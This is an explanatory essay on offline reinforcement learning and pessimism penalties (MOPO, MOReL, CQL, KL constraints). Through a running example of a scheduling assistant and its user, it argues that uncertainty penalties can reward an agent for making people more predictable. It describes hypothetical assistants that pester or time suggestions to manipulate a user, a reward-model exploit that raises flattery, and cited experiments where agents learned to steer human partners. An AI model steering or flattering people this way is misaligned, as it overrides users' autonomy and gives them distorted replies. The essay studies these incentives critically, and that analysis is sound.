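# When an agent should prefer states its world model understands, and when that becomes manipulation

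## Why a cautious agent prefers familiar situations, and why people complicate this

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns which actions earn it the most reward, a number that its designers assign to outcomes. Some agents plan with a world model, which is a learned model that predicts what happens next from the current state and the agent's action. No world model is accurate everywhere, so designers often give the agent a reason to stay in situations that its model predicts well. This is sound for a robot arm or a video game, but it is more troubling when the agent has to predict a person, because the agent may be able to improve its predictions by changing the person.

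An assistant plans the days of a woman called Ines. Every hour it receives a *state*, which includes the time, her calendar, where she is and how she slept. It picks an *action*, such as suggesting a run, booking a table, sending a reminder or staying quiet. It then receives a *reward*, such as a point for each planned activity that Ines does and later rates as worth doing. Its *policy* is the rule that links states to actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard notation, in which the aim is to find a policy π that maximises the expected total discounted reward, J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It also sets the *horizon*, which is how far ahead the agent counts rewards. The horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or ten hours when γ is 0.9 and about four days when it is 0.99.

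Ines will not put up with thousands of experimental days, so the assistant learns from a log of two years of her calendar, including the prompts of an older reminder app and what she did after each. The app is the logging policy, meaning the policy that produced the data. Learning from such a fixed record without trying new actions is called offline reinforcement learning. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, motivate the field with cases like this one, where patients, users or students are part of the "environment", nobody can simulate them well, and experiments on them can do harm. To do better than the old app, the assistant has to act differently from it, so it depends on answers to "what if" questions that the log does not contain.

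### Why a planner ends up where its model is wrong

Suppose three evenings are all worth exactly zero to Ines, and the assistant's estimates of them have independent errors with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so selecting the evening with the highest estimate causes the assistant to overestimate its value by 0.85 on average. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler (2006), *The optimizer's curse*, as reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*.

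A planner compares far more than three options, and its choices also determine which states come next, so it can steer toward the states whose value the model most overestimates. This is called model exploitation. In a case people still cite, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018, *World Models*) trained an agent inside a learned model of a shooting game, and the agent found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the model's monsters from ever firing a fireball. Such a policy fails in the real game despite doing well in the model, usually because it visits states far from the training data.

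Newer models still have this weakness. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained a policy inside a learned model of a ten-hero battle game and tested it in the real game. Policies trained only in the model won no real games. In later runs, the policy reached about 30 wins in 60 test games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. None of Kieto's measurements inside the model tracked the collapse, and the correlation between predicted reward and real wins was 0.23. The policy was learning to stop fighting, which looked attractive in the model. The model predicted the right number of fallen towers on games like those in its training set, but 1.79 times the real number on games the final policy played.

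*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another when their true ranking is the reverse. The paper proves that any set of policies with some continuous room for variation contains such a pair, unless the model ranks all the policies correctly or either the model's values or the true values are equal for every policy. This result alone is less alarming than it sounds, because even a trivial reversal counts. The paper's result about planning horizons is more useful. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and no predicted probability is off by more than one percentage point. If the model scores one plan higher but another is actually better, the paper's formula implies that over ten steps the two margins cannot both exceed about 0.8 points out of a possible 10. Over a hundred steps, that limit rises to about 50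 out of 100. An assistant that models Ines's next few hours fairly well may therefore have almost no grounds for its view of her week.

### What staying near the data buys

Jiang and Xie show the remedy, called pessimism, in a one-step problem. Pessimism lowers the estimated value of an option in proportion to the uncertainty of the estimate. Suppose the log contains sixty dinners with friends, enough for the assistant to place their value between 5 and 7. It also contains two late climbing sessions, both pleasant, with an estimated value of 8 and a plausible range from 2 to 14. An assistant that goes by the best estimate books the climbing, while one that compares the lower ends of the ranges books the dinner, because 5 is higher than 2.

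If the ranges contain the true values, the chosen option is worth at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the lower bound of the truly best option. The loss therefore can't exceed the gap between the best option's true value and its lower bound, even if the agent wildly overestimates every other option.

The same reasoning applies to plans. Levine and colleagues point out that if a policy keeps to regions where the model is accurate, the model's estimate of that policy's value is likely to be accurate too. This matters more for an offline agent than for one that can experiment because, as *MOPO* (2020) notes, the offline agent gets no new data to correct its mistakes. Kieto's experiments are consistent with this. Retraining the model on the policy's newest games did not stop the collapses by itself, but tying the policy to its best version so far did. With both measures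 and a small change to the reward, the policy won 70% of real games on the favoured side of the map.

In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods often achieve robustness by making the agent so pessimistic that it no longer generalises. For example, this assistant will never learn whether Ines loves climbing.

A familiar state is also not always safe. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) describes a navigating agent whose model was most certain about the obstacles it had already tracked and least certain about open space, so a penalty on uncertainty would have penalized open space more than those obstacles. Similarly, the month in Ines's log that the model predicts best could be one in which she kept skipping lunch.

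### Uncertainty, surprise and entropy

So far, "uncertainty" has meant several things, and the differences start to matter when the agent deals with people. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) points out that researchers use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" inconsistently and for more than two concepts. Here, both terms have narrow senses.

*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data or knowledge, so more data would reduce it. The log has no evenings Ines spent abroad, so the assistant does not know what she would do on one.

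*Aleatoric uncertainty* is the randomness that remains, given what the model observes, no matter how much data it has. Ines sometimes takes the tram home and sometimes walks, and the assistant can't tell from what it observes which she will do.

*Surprise* is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened. If the assistant gave the tram a 90% chance and walking a 10% chance, its surprise is 0.15 bits when she takes the tram and 3.3 bits when she walks.

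*Entropy* is average surprise under the true distribution, and it measures how varied behaviour is. If Ines really takes the tram home nine times in ten and walks otherwise, her journey has an entropy of 0.47 bits. If she is equally likely to walk or take the tram, the entropy is 1 bit.

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what the model observes. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds, notes that measuring an additional feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, and *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats the boundary as a modelling choice. With a rain forecast, the assistant can predict some of Ines's choices that had looked random, because she dislikes getting wet. When a model treats a person's variability as noise, much of that variability may come from reasons the sensors do not pick up.

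Now suppose the assistant thinks Ines is equally likely to take the tram or walk, when she actually chooses one of them nine times in ten. Its average surprise is 1 bit. Learning the true odds lowers that to 0.47 bits, and logging more journeys can't lower it further. It will fall below that only if the assistant observes more, as with the rain, or if Ines's choices vary less.

### Three ways to be less uncertain about a person

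An agent that loses reward for uncertainty can respond by *learning more*. It can ask Ines whether she likes climbing, wait and watch, or add a source of information. This takes time and sometimes reduces her privacy, but it leaves her as free to change as before.

A cautious agent can avoid the decision or hand it over, either by leaving Saturday blank or by telling Ines that the choice is hers. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) studies a cautious agent that has a human mentor and scores each plan by the lowest value that any model in a plausible set gives it. With high probability, such an agent gains nothing by causing an event of a certain class that has never happened before. This protects against strange catastrophes, but it does less to protect Ines from repetitive evenings, because another evening like yesterday's is not unprecedented.

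The agent can instead *change the person*. It can fill Ines's evenings with standing bookings, remind her until she gives in, and stop mentioning the alternatives, so that she does the same thing every Tuesday and its forecast becomes very accurate.

Staying out of an unmapped corridor is plainly different, in ordinary speech, from steering Ines away from unlogged evenings, but there is no such difference in the mathematics. This is the main reason the presence of people complicates the picture. The world model predicts the next state from the current state and the action, and Ines's habits, moods and plans are part of the state. A rule to keep to states the model predicts well therefore applies to them too. A robot that avoids the corridor leaves it as it was, while an assistant that steers Ines alters her life a little and may in time alter what she wants.

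People also change their behavior in response to an agent's plans. The log describes Ines under the old reminder app, and she may behave differently once the new assistant is in charge. In economics, the Lucas critique of 1976 is that rules based on an estimated model can fail when people adapt to the rules. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites this critique as related to model exploitation.

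Steering means acting to change what a person does or wants. It is not wrong in itself. For example, an alarm that Ines sets for herself is steering that she asked for. Manipulation is steering that fails a stated test of acceptability, such as openness, consent or respect for her reasoning. Learning and handing over can also go wrong, but that test is central only when the agent changes Ines.

### Holtman's remark

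In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), the systems researcher Koen Holtman argued that any powerful agent with an imperfect world model needs to discount uncertain predictions, since otherwise it has an unsafe incentive to exploit noise in the model's weak parts. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), he examined the effects of such a discount when people are present. His example is an agent that runs a car factory and is penalized if the expected standard deviation of its output is too high. The penalty encourages the agent to gather information and discourages gambles that raise average output but make actual output erratic. It also gives the agent an incentive to "pressure any humans in its environment to become more predictable".

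Suppose that if an assistant leaves Ines alone one evening, there is a 60% chance that she follows a plan worth 10 points. If it pesters her into a duller plan worth 6, she follows it 95% of the time. The averages are 6 and 5.7, so a planner that maximises expected reward leaves her alone. Subtracting one standard deviation from each lowers the scores to 1.1 and 4.4, so a planner with this penalty pesters her. The assistant knows all the odds exactly, so it has no epistemic uncertainty to be cautious about. The penalty still changes its choice because standard deviation measures total spread, including the spread that comes from Ines's freedom to change her mind.

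Holtman considers some of this pressure acceptable, noting that road safety engineering uses both overt and subtle signals to make drivers more predictable. He worries that the agent may unexpectedly apply so much pressure that it becomes incompatible with human freedom or dignity. People can then modify the penalty through the agent's input terminal, the channel by which they update its goals, and his design keeps the pressure from affecting how they use that terminal. The comparison with roads seems partly right, though drivers can read a road sign and dispute it with local officials. The remedy is weaker because it works only if somebody notices the pressure, and a gradual reduction in the variety of one person's evenings is easy to miss.

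Holtman makes this argument in two paragraphs of a long paper, without an experiment or a proof. An incentive also does not guarantee behaviour. The assistant will act on it only if its actions can influence Ines, its model has learned that they can, and its planning horizon is long enough to make the effort worthwhile. Still, the argument needs few assumptions, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell has made a similar claim about recommender systems that millions of people already use.

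Anyone choosing or judging a cautious objective for such an agent therefore needs to answer two questions. Can the agent stay cautious when it has little data without also gaining a reason to pressure people? And if the assistant predicts Ines much better after a year, what could an observer measure to tell whether it learned more about her, avoided the decisions it could not predict, or made her days more alike?

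## Choosing a pessimism penalty or data-support constraint

A designer can make an offline agent cautious by changing its reward, its world model, its value estimates or its policy. These options are more similar mathematically than they look, but they need different data and treat a single unfamiliar step differently.

### Penalising the reward or ending the episode

In *MOPO*, the designer trains a world model on the log, changes the reward from r(s, a) to r(s, a) − λu(s, a), and runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm inside the model. The term u(s, a) estimates how wrong the model is about what follows action a in state s, and λ sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of that estimated error. A dinner like sixty others in Ines's log keeps almost all of its reward, while a first weekend abroad loses much of it.

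The method comes with a guarantee, provided that u is never smaller than the model's true error, measured as a distance between the predicted and actual distributions of the next state. A mistake about the next state can at worst cost the agent everything it would have earned afterwards. If rewards never exceed r_max per step, that is r_max/(1 − γ). Setting λ to γ times this amount ensures that no policy's penalised return in the model exceeds its true return, so the agent is maximising a lower bound. The model can also underestimate a policy by as much as it can overestimate it. It follows that the policy π̂ that the agent ends up with satisfies

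J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λε(π)

for every other policy π, where ε(π) is the discounted sum of u along the path that π takes in the model.

How useful this guarantee is depends on the horizon. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the error u is 0.01 at every step, then with γ at 0.9, λ is 9 and ε(π) is 0.1, so the agent loses at most 1.8 points out of a possible 10. With γ at 0.99, the limit on the loss is 198 points, which guarantees nothing because the agent can earn at most 100.

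Nobody can confirm that u bounds the error when the model predicts a person. In practice, MOPO estimates u from the variance that its learned models predict, and λ becomes a setting to tune. That variance can include Ines's ordinary variability as well as gaps in the log. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), MOPO's creators tried only one such estimate, and later researchers tested several others. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) still uses a version of the method, which penalises epistemic uncertainty, to train policies for real robots.

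*MOReL* (2020) instead changes the world model, classifying every state-action pair as known or unknown. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), MOReL compares several models trained on the same log and treats a pair as unknown if the predictions differ by more than a threshold. An unknown pair gives a large negative reward, −κ, and sends the imagined episode to a state called HALT, which it cannot leave.

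Suppose each evening of Ines's week is worth 5 points, except that the model gives 9 to an unfamiliar outing on Wednesday. If MOPO subtracts 3 points for the uncertainty, it scores the week with the outing at 36 and the ordinary week at 35, so it plans the outing. In MOReL, the imagined week stops on Wednesday with a penalty, and the estimate of 9 no longer counts. *MOPO* presents its softer rule as an advantage because the agent can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar ground. MOReL's harder rule seems better where one bad step could do lasting harm, as with a change to a patient's medication.

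MOReL's guarantee has a weakness similar to MOPO's. *Offline Learning for Planning* (2020) explains that the agent comes close to the best policy if the log matches the real starting states, the model is accurate in the known region, and the best policy takes a long time to leave that region. The part of the loss tied to this last condition shrinks like γᵀ, where T is the number of steps before the best policy first meets an unknown state-action pair. With γ at 0.9, that factor is 0.35 when T is 10 and 0.015 when T is 40.

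Some newer designs combine the two. In *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut off an imagined episode when the predicted next state looks too implausible. Until then, they penalise disagreement about value. They argue that disagreement about the next state, the more common choice, can be a poor guide to where an agent overestimates its prospects. For example, the models may disagree about whether Ines will walk home or take the tram, but this hardly matters if she gets to dinner on time either way.

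### Lower confidence bounds and what they cost

PEVI and LCB-Q build caution into their value estimates. PEVI, or pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the end of the planning period. At each step it estimates an action's value from the logged outcomes, subtracts a margin that is larger where there is less relevant data, and uses the reduced value to estimate values at the step before. LCB-Q works without a world model. It updates action values one logged transition at a time, subtracting a margin that shrinks as the same state and action recur. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, credits Jin, Yang and Wang and, separately, Shi and colleagues with developing this kind of pessimism. MOPO's penalty is similar, and *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likens it to the negative bonus in one such method.

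Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) report in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that model-based methods can make the best possible use of limited data, including in the offline case, while many classical model-free methods fall short in some regimes. Model-free methods need less memory. These theoretical results are for problems with a finite list of states and actions, so they don't directly apply to a person's life.

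The margin usually shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of relevant observations, because the typical error of an average shrinks at that rate. Suppose the assistant must choose between two kinds of evening, which Ines rates from 0 to 1. Option A has averaged 0.70 over 400 evenings and option B has averaged 0.90 over 4. If the margin is 1/√n, it is 0.05 for A and 0.50 for B, so the penalised values are 0.65 and 0.40. The assistant therefore chooses A, although it would choose B without the penalty.

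If B's true value is 0.85 and A's is 0.70, the pessimistic agent loses 0.15 every evening by choosing A, or about 55 points over a year. If someone else arranged more B evenings and B's average settled at 0.85, the agent would switch to B once the log held 26 B evenings. But four evenings are too few to rule out a true value of 0.45 for B, in which case the same rule would gain the agent 0.25 an evening.

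The size of the margin therefore depends on which mistake the designer judges worse. If the evenings are independent, a margin of 1/√n leaves at most a 13.5% chance that an option's true value is below its penalised value. Lowering that limit to 1% requires a margin of about 1.5/√n. The agent switches to B if the margin is below about 0.44/√n.

### Why one well-covered path is enough

An agent that acts on its estimates without a penalty needs a log that covers every policy it might choose, which is called all-policy coverage. With a valid penalty, the agent can do worse than a good policy only by undervaluing it, and it undervalues that policy badly only if the log has little data on the states and actions the policy visits. The log therefore needs to cover only one good policy, which is called single-policy coverage.

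In the example, if the margins are valid, the pessimist can lose at most twice the margin of whichever option is truly better. That limit is 0.10 if A is better, however little the log contains about B, but it is 1.00 if B is better, which makes the guarantee useless in that case.

Steier measures coverage with a concentrability coefficient, which is roughly the largest ratio of how often a good policy takes an action in a given state to how often that state and action appear in the log. If a good policy would take Ines climbing one evening in five, but she climbs on only one evening in two hundred in the log, the ratio is 40. The agent needs more data as this ratio grows. If the log contains no climbing, the ratio is infinite, and more data from the same source can't ensure an improvement without further assumptions. Steier advises designers with poor coverage to estimate a range for each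 policy's value and delay deployment until they have better data.

With people, the path includes changes in the person. A policy that turned Ines into a regular climber would soon leave her with different friends and different tastes, and two years of data on her good days under the old app do not cover that. A pessimistic assistant will tend to leave her as she is, and if she starts to change on her own, it has some reason to nudge her back toward how she was when the data was collected.

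### Keeping to logged actions

CQL and BCQ do without a world model and without an explicit estimate of uncertainty. CQL, or conservative Q-learning, trains a Q-function, which gives the return an agent can expect if it takes a certain action now and follows its policy afterwards. To the ordinary training error it adds

α(log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_logged)),

averaged over the log, as Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set it out. The first term is close to the highest value that any action has in that state, so training pushes down whichever actions look best and holds up the ones in the log. Suppose a logged dinner has a value of 5 and two unlogged options have 8 and 4. The bracket comes to 3.07. If training lowers the 8 to 4, it falls to 0.55.

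BCQ, or batch-constrained Q-learning, restricts which actions the agent considers. It trains a second model to imitate the logging policy, uses that model to generate plausible actions for the current state, makes at most small adjustments to them, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. If the old app never suggested climbing, BCQ will hardly ever generate it as an option. Fang and colleagues note that both methods can be too conservative when the logged decisions were poor and doing better requires generalising beyond them. *MOPO* adds that such methods guard against unfamiliar actions but consider only states already in the log.

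Staying near the logging policy does let a designer check the new policy against the log before deploying it. The simplest method is importance sampling, which gives a logged episode more weight if the new policy would have been more likely than the logging policy to produce it. Jiang and Xie show that the number of episodes needed can grow like Cᴴ, where H is the number of steps and C is the largest ratio of the new policy's probability for an action to the logging policy's. Over ten steps, Cᴴ is about 2.6 when C is 1.1 and 1,024 when C is 2.

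Language-model training often uses a soft constraint of this kind. Reinforcement learning has become, in the words of Chen and colleagues, a "cornerstone" of fine-tuning and aligning these models. The language model is the policy, a reply is an action, and the reward often comes from a second model that has learned to predict human ratings. This reward model is most reliable on replies like the ones people rated, so a language model can exploit it much as a planner exploits a world model. To limit this, trainers can subtract

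τ log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

from the reward for reply y to prompt x. Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the same language model before this stage of training, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the new model's replies, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model.

This has the same form as MOPO's r − λu, except that u now measures how much more likely the trained model is than the reference model to give a reply. The penalty is infinite for any reply the reference model would never give, so the constraint is strict there. For other replies it is soft, and the best policy gives each one a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/τ). Suppose the reference model flatters the user in 10% of its replies to some question and is candid in the rest, and the reward model scores flattery one point higher. With τ at 1, the trained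 model flatters 23% of the time. With τ at 0.1, it flatters more than 99.9% of the time.

A KL penalty depends on how unusual a reply is for the reference model, not on how well anyone understands the reply's effect on the reader. It protects reasonably well against bizarre replies that happen to score highly, but much less against a form of influence that already appears occasionally in the reference model's replies.

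For all of these designs, the choice depends mostly on what the designer has to work with and how much harm one bad step could do.

| Design | What it needs | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised reward (MOPO) | A world model and an error estimate that is rarely too low | The agent can recover from a few unfamiliar steps |
| Ended episodes (MOReL) | A world model and a threshold for "unknown" | One unfamiliar step could do lasting harm |
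| Lower confidence bounds (PEVI, LCB-Q) | A sound measure of how much data bears on each choice | States and actions are few, or the designer needs a provable margin |
| Lowered values (CQL) | A log with varied actions in similar states | A good world model is out of reach |
| Nearness to the logging policy (BCQ) | A log of mostly good decisions | The old policy needs improving, not replacing |
| KL penalty | A reference model with acceptable habits | Human ratings cover only some of the possible replies |

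### What extreme pessimism can guarantee

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter worked out what pessimism could achieve with unlimited computing power. Their agent considers only the most probable world models, enough to cover a share β of its belief, and ranks plans by their worst case among those models. If the worst case is zero for every plan, or if the agent's mentor seems likely to do much better, the mentor chooses the action.

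Let E be some event that has never happened. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with high probability, the agent will never be the first to cause E, though the mentor might be. This holds even if nobody has described or thought of E in advance. The proof uses a variant of the true world that is identical until E happens, after which all rewards are zero. The agent can't distinguish the two worlds before E happens, so if β is close enough to 1, the variant stays among the models it considers. Its worst-case estimate of the reward from causing E is then zero, so it does something else or defers to the mentor.

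The probability of success is at least 1 − (1 − β)/w, where w is the probability that the agent initially gives to this variant. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee needs a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter note that the relevant probabilities can become much larger if the agent first spends a long period only watching the mentor act.

The theorem assumes that the true world is in the agent's set of models, and that a program could recognise E from the agent's history within certain limits on time and memory. Nobody can run such an agent except with very simple sets of models. The agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and almost stops asking for help, but the paper gives no figure for how long that takes.

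Another limit matters more for steering. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, in a world where heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing heads noticeably more than half the time, and an observer eventually becomes 99% certain that the choices don't come from a fair coin. That event has never happened before, and it is consistent with the theorem only because the theorem makes an exception for the mentor. When β is close to 1, a toss by the mentor almost always completes the event, even though the agent's own choices may have contributed most to it. A long run of ordinary suggestions could shift a person's habits in the same way, with the person taking the last step herself.

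### The case for planning without a penalty

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) argues that designers accept the drawbacks of pessimism too readily. Its simplest case is a choice between two arms of a slot machine. The log covers only one arm, which pays out half the time. Predictions from a set of learned reward models vary about ten times as much for the other arm, so an agent with a large enough penalty never tries it. Ni and colleagues instead train an agent to do well on average across all the models and to adapt to what it observes after deployment. This agent tries the unlogged arm briefly and then settles on whichever arm is better. Over 100 pulls, it earns slightly less than the penalized agent if the unlogged arm is worse and clearly more if that arm is much better.

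For longer tasks, their algorithm, NEUBAY, uses 100 world models, no penalty and very long imagined episodes. The length keeps overestimation down. Agents commonly imagine a few steps and then add a learned estimate of the reward that follows, which is the part most prone to overestimation. After H imagined steps, that estimate is multiplied by γᴴ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, it keeps 95% of its size after 5 steps but only 8% after 256. Long episodes normally let the model's errors build up, so NEUBAY rescales the model's internal features to keep its predictions within bounds. It also stops an episode once the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the log, though many episodes still run for hundreds of steps.

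NEUBAY's results are good but uneven. Scores are scaled so that 100 is about expert level. NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on a standard set of simulated walking and running tasks, against 83.6 for the best conservative method, and 64.7 against 73.3 on a similar set with narrower data. It also trailed the best model-based methods on tasks with a robotic hand (21.1 against 28.1) and in mazes (28.8 against 64.9). It had the best average on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant. Data coverage explains much of the variation. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage.

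Ni and colleagues tested adding a pessimism penalty to NEUBAY. A light penalty hardly changed its average score on the walking and running tasks, while the heaviest lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. On one of those datasets, however, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. These results are strong evidence against using a heavy penalty by default, but weaker evidence against caution in general, because NEUBAY already stops imagined episodes at the edge of the data, which is itself a data-support constraint.

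The approach is also harder to use with people than with simulated robots. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, as is common on these benchmarks, but an assistant would have to run those tests on Ines. The agent also has to experiment after deployment. Risking one disappointing climbing session to find out whether she likes climbing is acceptable, but experimenting with an unfamiliar drug dose is not, and Ni and colleagues suggest bringing penalties back where safety is critical. Long imagined episodes also let a planner account for effects on a person that take weeks to appear, including the benefits of steering her.

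### Influence assembled from familiar behaviour

None of these designs treats influence over a person as unfamiliar in itself. Hong and colleagues show a possible consequence in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. They recorded pairs of people playing 20 long games under the normal rules. In 5 more, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters, without the other player knowing. They then used CQL to train an agent on these recordings with a different goal. In one kitchen, a soup was worth double if the human partner delivered it.

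The agent learned to put a plate on the counter next to its partner and walk away. In one game the partner dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. Hong and colleagues checked the recordings and found that nobody had done this to a partner, but some players had picked up a plate by mistake and left it on a counter, and others had picked up a plate because it was close by. CQL could join these two behaviors because the first ends in the kind of situation where the second begins, and the value of the delivered soup passes back from the second to the first.

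Ten people played with the trained agents, 30 games with each method in each kitchen. The agent trained with CQL earned more than either the agents that imitated the recordings or an agent trained in simulation. Its results also improved sharply between the start and end of a game.

In a second experiment, Hong and colleagues gave the agent an estimate of its partner's current strategy. It learned to block the way to the onions until the partner went for the more valuable tomatoes, and then return to its own work. To check where its advantage with real people came from, they paired each agent with a scripted partner that always fetched onions. All the agents then did about equally well, which suggests that the advantage came from changing what people did. This second agent had learned from games in which one player knew about the tomato bonus and had a reason to steer the other, so the evidence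 that agents can learn influence nobody had demonstrated comes from the first experiment.

Ten people in a cooking game are a small sample, and the influence was mild and arguably helpful. Hong and colleagues warn that the same ability could do harm if the agent has the wrong objective. The mechanism does not depend on the game, because a constraint on individual actions leaves their order almost unrestricted. Ten familiar actions allow 100,000 different sequences of five.

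Staying within the data therefore does not prevent an assistant from steering its user. Ines's log may show that she accepts the first suggestion she gets after a bad night and rarely cancels once a friend has confirmed. An assistant could learn to wait for a morning when she is tired to suggest the booking it wants, then message the friend straight away, and the log covers both steps well.

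## Checking whether the penalty targets missing data or human variability

An assistant can steer Ines using only steps that the log covers well, so a designer also has to check whether the penalty gives it a reason to do so. More data will shrink a penalty that measures gaps in the log, but not one that measures the variety in Ines's own behaviour. The assistant can reduce that second kind only by avoiding her less predictable evenings or by making them more predictable. Researchers call both kinds uncertainty penalties, so a designer can't tell from the name which one an agent has.

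### Splitting the variance

Suppose the assistant has trained several world models on the same log, and each forecasts how many minutes Ines will stay out tomorrow. Let Y be the number of minutes and m a model picked at random from the set, which researchers call an ensemble. The law of total variance splits the variance of Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | m)] + Var(E[Y | m]).

The first part is the average of the variances that the individual models predict. The second is the variance of their mean forecasts, so it measures how much the models disagree. As suitable models receive more data, their disagreement shrinks towards zero, while the average predicted variance settles at the variability that remains given what the models observe. Designers therefore use the average predicted variance to estimate aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

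Three models forecast how long Ines will spend on three different evening activities. For a familiar dinner, their mean forecasts are 90, 100 and 110 minutes, each with a standard deviation of 30. The average variance is 900 and the variance of the means is only 67, so almost all of the spread comes from Ines's own variability. For a hike she has never taken, the means are 60, 120 and 180, again with standard deviations of 30. The average variance is still 900, but the variance of the means is 2,400. For a visit to her sister, which Ines makes often and cuts short or extends as she likes, all three models predict a mean of 100 minutes with a standard deviation of 60. The variance is therefore 3,600, and none of it comes from disagreement between the models.

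A few more hikes would remove most of the uncertainty about hiking, but no amount of data would make her visits to her sister more regular.

### What common penalties measure

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six penalties that a designer can compute from an ensemble. MOPO's penalty is the largest spread that any single model predicts, and Lu and colleagues label it "Max Aleatoric". MOReL's measure is the largest difference between two models' mean forecasts, so it reflects disagreement alone. The ensemble standard deviation is the square root of the whole sum above and combines both parts. For the three evenings, in minutes, they come to:

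| Evening | Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | Largest disagreement (MOReL) | Ensemble standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar dinner | 30 | 20 | 31 |
| First hike | 30 | 120 | 57 |
| Visit to her sister | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The hike is no more uncertain than the dinner by MOPO's measure, and the visit is the most uncertain of the three. MOReL's measure gives the hike by far the largest penalty and the visit none. The ensemble standard deviation is almost the same for the hike and the visit, although the hike is unfamiliar and the visit is only irregular.

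*MOPO* presents its penalty as an estimate of both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, rather than aleatoric uncertainty alone, and *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) and *VIPO* (2025) repeat that description. The description is partly right, because a network that predicts a variance with every forecast can increase it wherever its forecasts fit badly. The predicted variance therefore often grows in unfamiliar situations as well as in variable ones.

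Lu and colleagues used simulated robots to measure how well each penalty tracks a model's real errors. They trained models on one dataset and tested them on data from other policies. For a running robot, the rank correlation between penalty and error was 0.78 for MOPO's measure, 0.79 for the largest disagreement and 0.82 for the ensemble standard deviation. In a harder test, they trained policies inside the models with no penalty, picked the five that exploited the models most, and replayed their actions in the real simulator. The three correlations fell to 0.58, 0.58 and 0.61.

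The close similarity of the three measures here is misleading for anyone who works with people, because these robots are deterministic: the same action in the same state always has the same result. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* explains that a model's errors in such an environment are entirely epistemic, so even a penalty on predicted variance can only reflect missing data or a weak model. In a noisy environment, predicted variance also includes real randomness. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that research on offline planning with learned models had so far dealt only with deterministic environments.

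Their results also favour the measure that mixes the two parts. Using the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty, with imagined episodes of 20 steps and the same setting for every task, they reached an average score of 49.0, 43% above MOPO's. That penalty suits a robot with no variability of its own, but a designer who uses it for an assistant also penalises the assistant for Ines's variability.

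### Avoiding both kinds on purpose

In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) deliberately combine the two kinds of uncertainty. At each imagined step, their algorithm, 1R2R, draws several possible next states from the ensemble and makes the least valuable ones more likely. The agent therefore trains in a world where outcomes are somewhat worse than its models predict. The algorithm does not distinguish between bad states that come from disagreement among the models and those that come from real variation in outcomes.

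For a simple case with bell-shaped forecasts, Rigter and colleagues prove that the value of the next state has variance K²(σ_A² + σ_E²). Here σ_A is the randomness that each model predicts, σ_E is the disagreement between models, and K is how steeply value changes with the state. An agent that judges each step by the average of the worst 10% of outcomes subtracts about 1.75 standard deviations from the expected value.

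The factor K matters when the state includes a person. If Ines is equally well off whether she goes out or stays in, K is zero, and with an accurate value estimate that variety is not penalized. A penalty on the spread of the next state lacks this factor, so it also penalizes harmless variety. But K is not zero when Ines can abandon a plan that earns the agent reward, so 1R2R would still count her freedom to do so as a risk. Holtman's argument about pressure on people to be predictable has the same structure.

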